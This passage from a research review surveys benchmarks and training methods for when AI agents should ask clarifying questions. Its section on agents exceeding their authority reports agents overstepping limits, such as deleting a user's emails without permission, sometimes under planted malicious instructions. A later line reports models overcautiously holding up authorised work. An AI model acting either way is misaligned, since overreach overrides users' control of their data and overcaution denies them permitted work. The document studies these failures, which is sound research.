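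The operator sends at most 15 messages and answers only questions about specific things, such as a named vehicle, so an agent that asks "Any other constraints?" learns nothing.

A plan has a loss of 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if nobody could carry it out. In between, the loss is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. The researchers price a missing fact h by its minimax regret:

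price of h = the smallest, over all plans, of (the larger of the plan's loss if h is true and its loss if h is false)

In one task, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's return deadline, but today it must be back by 10:00. The best routes that meet the earlier deadline are about 35% longer, so this fact scores 0.35. Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important, but the best routes are the same whether or not the agent knows this, so this fact scores 0. The researchers call such a matched but useless fact a "twin". The 43 tasks contain 131 facts that matter and 95 twins.

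A fact's value depends on what else the agent knows. Once the agent has all the other facts, the value of knowing vehicle 1's deadline drops to 0.007. Knowing the 25-minute limit on each ride is worth 0 by itself but 0.14 once the agent knows the rest, much as the questions about the two Sams were useful only together.

Learning bad news can also have a value of 0. In the sweet-making task, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best recipe. The true price of maltose does change the recipe, so only the maltose price is worth asking about.

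Minimax regret ignores probabilities, so these values measure how much a fact could matter, not how likely the agent should have thought it was. Every hidden fact in the benchmark is true, so an agent could lose marks for sensibly skipping a question about something very improbable.

### What the agents asked about

The table shows how four models did on all 43 tasks. The last two columns give the share of useful facts and of twins that each model learned before it submitted its first plan.

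| Model | Questions per task | First plans nobody could carry out | Useful facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 3% | 0% |

When the same models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. They could solve most of the problems once they had the facts, but they didn't gather those facts on their own.

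GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions. The other three asked many but chose them badly, learning useful facts only slightly more often than twins. That difference disappeared on the 17 larger tasks whose best plans the researchers could verify. There, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins.

An agent with a solver should be able to do better by drafting a plan before it asks. If the draft brings vehicle 2 back at 10:15, a 10:40 deadline for its return wouldn't change the plan, so the agent can save its questions for vehicle 1. *From Questions to Decisions* suggests using the solver to rank questions by regret, but doesn't test an agent that does so.

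The ban on general questions makes these tasks harder than some real ones. A dispatcher who heard "Is anything different today?" would probably mention the van that has to be back early. The failure rates of 58% to 98% may therefore overstate how often agents would fail when working with a cooperative person. The comparison between useful facts and twins is sounder, because the ban applied equally to both.

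Plans improved a great deal after rejection. With up to two revisions, the average loss fell from 0.60–0.98 to 0.42–0.62, and even GLM-5.3 Flash improved from 0.98 to 0.62. A test that scored only the final plan would hide most of the difference between an agent that asks and one that submits a guess and waits for complaints. That difference matters in a real depot, where the vans might already have left on the first guess.

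### What people leave out when they reject a plan

Before testing the four models, the researchers had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planning agent. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of people's replies rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the operator with ordinary instructions left out the fact only 7% of the time.

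Most tests of clarifying questions use a simulated user, so how far anyone can trust them depends partly on whether that user explains what went wrong or just says "no". A simulated user who always explains makes acting first look better than it is. A bare "no" is enough when a request has two possible readings, but when it has ten equally likely readings, a "no" leaves nine and the assistant still has to ask.

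The calculations for the folder also treated noticing a mistake and correcting it as one event. If these participants are typical, an assistant that expects 90% of dissatisfied users to object may get a usable correction from only about half of them.

But the agent's first plans were worse with the simulated operator. Of these, 49% were impossible to carry out, compared with 33% with people. After revisions, the figures were 6% and 8%, because the agent improved less after people rejected its plans. A simulated user can make an agent look better or worse than it would with people, and the final score may not show this.

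The researchers then adjusted their simulated operator to behave more like the participants. The adjusted operator leaves out the correcting fact 48% of the time, and they used it for the results in the table. The participants were playing a role, with notes to read from and software that checked each plan. Real dispatchers, with their own vans at stake, might explain more, or might be too busy to explain anything.

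### Too few questions, too many, or the wrong ones

Four other benchmarks remove or alter information in complete tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shortens software bug reports until much of the detail is gone. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) deletes one or two details at a time, then runs agents on the result to see which deletions do harm. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) puts three to five gaps or contradictions into each task, most of which an agent can discover only after it starts work. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) makes the clues in multi-step web searches vague or wrong, in a benchmark called DiscoBench.

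| Benchmark | Tasks | How it scores asking | Models tested | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambig-SWE, Vijayvargiya and colleagues | 500 code repairs | Faults fixed with and without questions | Six, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 | Too few questions unless told to ask |
| LHAW, Pu and colleagues | 285 variants of office, coding and software-tool tasks | Extra success per question | Five, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Too many from GPT-5.2, too few from Gemini |
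| HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues | 300 coding and database tasks | Share of gaps found and share of questions on target | Four, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Too few, and many off target |
| DiscoBench, Tao and colleagues | 211 searches, mostly in Chinese | Whether the agent asks at the ambiguous steps and gets the missing clue | Eleven, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | Too few, with more searching instead |

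In all four, a language model played the user and answered truthfully and immediately, so the gains from asking are those an agent could achieve with an ideal respondent. Newer models have overtaken most of those tested, so the kinds of failure are more informative than the failure rates.

In Ambig-SWE, the oldest of the four, the models almost never asked questions unless their instructions told them to. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with the full reports. But some questions were wasteful. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, got the answer, and then searched the code again anyway. It fixed 52% of the faults when it asked this and 55% when it didn't.

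Trinh and colleagues combine two measures into one score, Ask-F1. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a real gap. Then:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions to find four of five gaps would have 80% recall but 8% precision, and would score only 14.5%. The formula stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. But it counts every gap and every wasted question equally, so it measures something closer to information gain than to the value of information.

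On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found the most gaps, 61%, and 54% of its questions were on target. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14%, although its questions were on target about as often. On coding tasks, no model found more than 37% of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know so much about ordinary programming practice that they fill gaps with plausible defaults.

Success rates fell much further. With full information, the models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts. When they had to discover the gaps and ask, the best model solved about 39% of them and about a tenth of the coding tasks. These drops make the agents' judgement look worse than it is, because an agent must fill every gap to pass a task. An agent with a 60% chance of finding each of four gaps will find all four only 13% of the time.

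HiL-Bench also supports looking before asking. Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database. An agent that asks all its questions before inspecting anything will miss most of what it needs to know.

Agents can also search for too long, however. On DiscoBench, agents that searched and then asked the user got past 93% of the ambiguous steps. Those that guessed after little searching got past 57%, and those that searched repeatedly and then guessed got past 52%. Tao and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps searching has often already found several candidates and should ask the user. Part of the difference may arise because agents search longest on the hardest steps, and the simulated user always had a clue that resolved the ambiguity.

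Knowing when to ask was a separate skill from knowing what to ask. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per search, but 95% of them were on target. Telling the models that requests might be ambiguous made them much better at noticing ambiguity, but raised their average accuracy only from 28.6% to 33.7%.

LHAW contains the clearest example of agents asking often. On tasks that need several software tools, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each solved 32 more out of every 100 tasks when they could ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked about 15 questions for each extra task it solved, while Claude asked about 6.

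On code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked about 13 questions for each extra task it solved, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude asked in only 11% of its attempts and stayed at 79%. If a working repair saves a programmer an hour and each question takes a minute, 13 questions are well worth asking, and Claude asked too little. Gain per question doesn't show whether an agent asks enough, since an agent could maximise it by asking one excellent question and skipping several good ones.

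### What usage data can and can't show

Benchmarks use tasks that researchers have deliberately added flaws to, so they can't show how often real users run into these problems. Anthropic's study of real Claude Code use found that it asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted it more often as complexity rose, but this increase was smaller, and Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

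Needing test results or other diagnostic information accounted for 21% of Claude Code's stops, and needing passwords or access for 12%. Users had different reasons for interrupting:

| Why users interrupted | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
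| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| They changed the requirements | 5% |

The interruptions in the top row hint that Claude Code asks too little, because it could have requested some of that context. But the category also includes corrections of plain mistakes, which no question would have prevented.

Experienced users let Claude Code run without approvals more often than new users did, but they also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Anthropic attributes this to users moving from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A rising interruption rate can therefore mean closer supervision rather than a worse agent.

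These rates don't show whether the questions were worth asking. An agent that asked in a tenth of its turns could have picked the turns where it most needed help, or picked turns at random. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as a planning mode may affect its behaviour. Asking more on complex tasks is only weak evidence of good judgment, since a longer task gives even a poor questioner more to ask about.

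A developer could learn more by having the agent record, before it asks each question, what it would do without an answer. If the answer matches the recorded guess, the question didn't change what the agent did. If it doesn't match, the developer would still need to know how much worse acting on the guess would have been. In the folder example, four answers in five confirm the assistant's guess, yet asking is still slightly better on average than acting on the guess.

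### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also understand a request perfectly and still do more than the user allowed. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes the list but also archives and deletes some of the emails without her permission, though she loses nothing important.

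The researchers collected 44 real cases of this kind and built 286 test tasks from them. For each task, they specified in advance which actions would exceed the user's instructions. They ran four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort in three kinds of agent software, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents took such actions in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model and software to 26.6% for the worst.

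The tasks reproduce situations in which agents had already gone wrong, with pressures that make them more likely to do so again, so the figure doesn't mean that agents overstep on one real request in five. It is better evidence that the problem persists across current models than of how common it is.

Agents overstepped less often when they consulted the user. They did so before finishing in 31.8% of runs, and they overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task. Asking may still not be the cause, since an agent cautious enough to ask may also be cautious in other ways. Even if asking caused the whole difference, agents that always asked would still overstep in 14% of runs, only about a quarter less often than now.

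Two other results suggest that agents weren't weighing the consequences very carefully. They overstepped about as often when it would cause direct harm (17.9%) as when it wouldn't (20.8%), and the difference could easily be chance. They also overstepped more under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when someone had planted malicious instructions (17.6%). Training may have made them better at recognising attacks than at recognising the limits of a normal request.

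More reasoning didn't help either, as the rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that extra reasoning even led to fewer questions, though it improved results on DiscoBench.

Agents can also be too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) points out that the tests by Zhang and colleagues measure only overreach, and cites another benchmark, SteerBench-Work, in which models judged actions shown to them. Those models held up authorised work far more often than they let unsafe work through. A model may therefore be overcautious when reviewing an action but careless when doing a task itself.

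### Why training can discourage questions

As Laidlaw and colleagues explained, this is partly because raters often judge one reply at a time. Suppose 70% of the people who send a certain request want reading A. When raters compare a finished answer for A with a clarifying question, the 70% who want A prefer the answer because it immediately gives them what they need. If training follows the majority, the model learns to answer for A every time, and the other 30% always get the wrong answer.

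When the whole conversation is rated, the guess still satisfies 70% of people, but the question followed by a suitable answer satisfies nearly everyone after a short delay. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, describe an earlier method of this kind by Zhang, Knox and Choi, which simulates how a conversation would continue after each reply and labels the better reply accordingly. Li, Wu and Meng object that this binary label can't show how much a question helped.

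Agents that learn by completing tasks may get no chance to learn when to ask. Trinh and colleagues observe that most benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful question. If training tasks have the same form, the agent never needs to ask, and a question only uses up a turn.

Training a model on examples of clarifying questions isn't always enough to make it ask them. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on example conversations that contained such questions. Its answers improved, but it never asked a question on their main test.

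### Rewarding useful questions

Li and colleagues then added reinforcement learning, in a method they call CIGAsk. It rewards the model separately for the quality of its final answer, for what it asks, and for when it asks.

To score a question, CIGAsk uses a frozen copy of the model, which doesn't change during training. It compares the probability this copy gives to the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

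gain from the reply = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is log 3, or about 1.1. The model gets 0.3 times this amount for the question, or about 0.33. It gets nothing for a vague question whose answer leaves the probability unchanged.

The reward for timing depends on whether a request is labeled ambiguous. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request. It loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns nothing extra.

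The main test was a set of questions about tables in financial reports, and 16% of the questions were ambiguous. For example, one question is about the amount of a tax loss but doesn't specify the year, and the financial table lists both 2018 and 2019. The methods in the results table all used the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The answer score runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
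|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0% | 0% | 0.31 |
| Instructed always to ask first | 100% | 100% | 0.18 |
| Instructed to choose | 33% | 41% | 0.48 |
| Trained on examples | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
| CIGAsk | 87% | 26% | 0.80 |

CIGAsk is a large improvement over the untrained model, which asked more often about clear requests than ambiguous ones when it had the choice. But clear requests are much more common than ambiguous ones, so the trained model would still ask many unnecessary questions. In 1,000 requests with this mix, it would ask for clarification on roughly 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so about three-fifths of the requests it asked about would have needed no question. The answer score doesn't count the time users spend on these questions, and the simulated user can't be annoyed by them.

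Trinh and colleagues also used reinforcement learning. They gave a 32-billion-parameter model a reward of 0.3 for each question that asked about a gap, subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and added a final reward for the share of gaps it found. After training on 120 tasks, the model found more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and solved more tasks. Training on database work also improved its questions about code, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something general about recognising gaps.

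Both reward schemes have a built-in cut-off. Under CIGAsk's timing reward alone, asking raises the expected reward when the chance that a request is ambiguous exceeds one in three. Under HiL-Bench's rewards for individual questions, it does so when the chance that a question hits a gap exceeds one in four. Neither cut-off depends on how much damage a wrong guess would do or how busy the user is, which is also the weakness of a fixed confidence level.

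*Asking What Matters* (2026) partly fixes this for software engineering. It measures how much different kinds of missing information affect whether an agent completes a task, then uses the results to decide which questions to reward. This brings training closer to rewarding the value of information, although a kind of detail that rarely matters can still be decisive in a particular task.

### What developers tell their models to do

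The developers' written guidance is closer to the theory than these training rewards are. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* tells an assistant talking with a user to attempt most unclear requests and mention what further information would help, unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the request is too unclear to attempt. In effect, the assistant should act first when its user can easily correct it.

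Askell and colleagues give Claude similar advice for long tasks. Waiting for a person can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to keep working, such as asking a question and continuing in the meantime, or making its choices clear and reversible. They say a pause is most likely to be worthwhile right before a destructive action.

Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask about ambiguous tasks, and urges other developers to do the same with their models. It argues against rules that would require people to approve every action, because such rules would slow the work without necessarily making it safer.

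This guidance leaves the model to judge how bad a mistake or an interruption would be, but users can help by saying how available they are. Pu and colleagues tested this by adding a note about the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions for the LHAW tool tasks. Claude asked 266 questions over 300 attempts when the note described a user waiting to answer, and 124 when it described a busy executive whom Claude should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure.

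The extra questions helped somewhat. Being able to ask raised the share of intermediate goals that Claude met by 26 percentage points with the waiting user and by 17 with the executive. Claude also cut back on questions in roughly the right situations. It asked most often, about once per attempt, when the missing detail was essential and the user was waiting, and least often, about once in every five attempts, when it could work out the detail itself and the user was busy.
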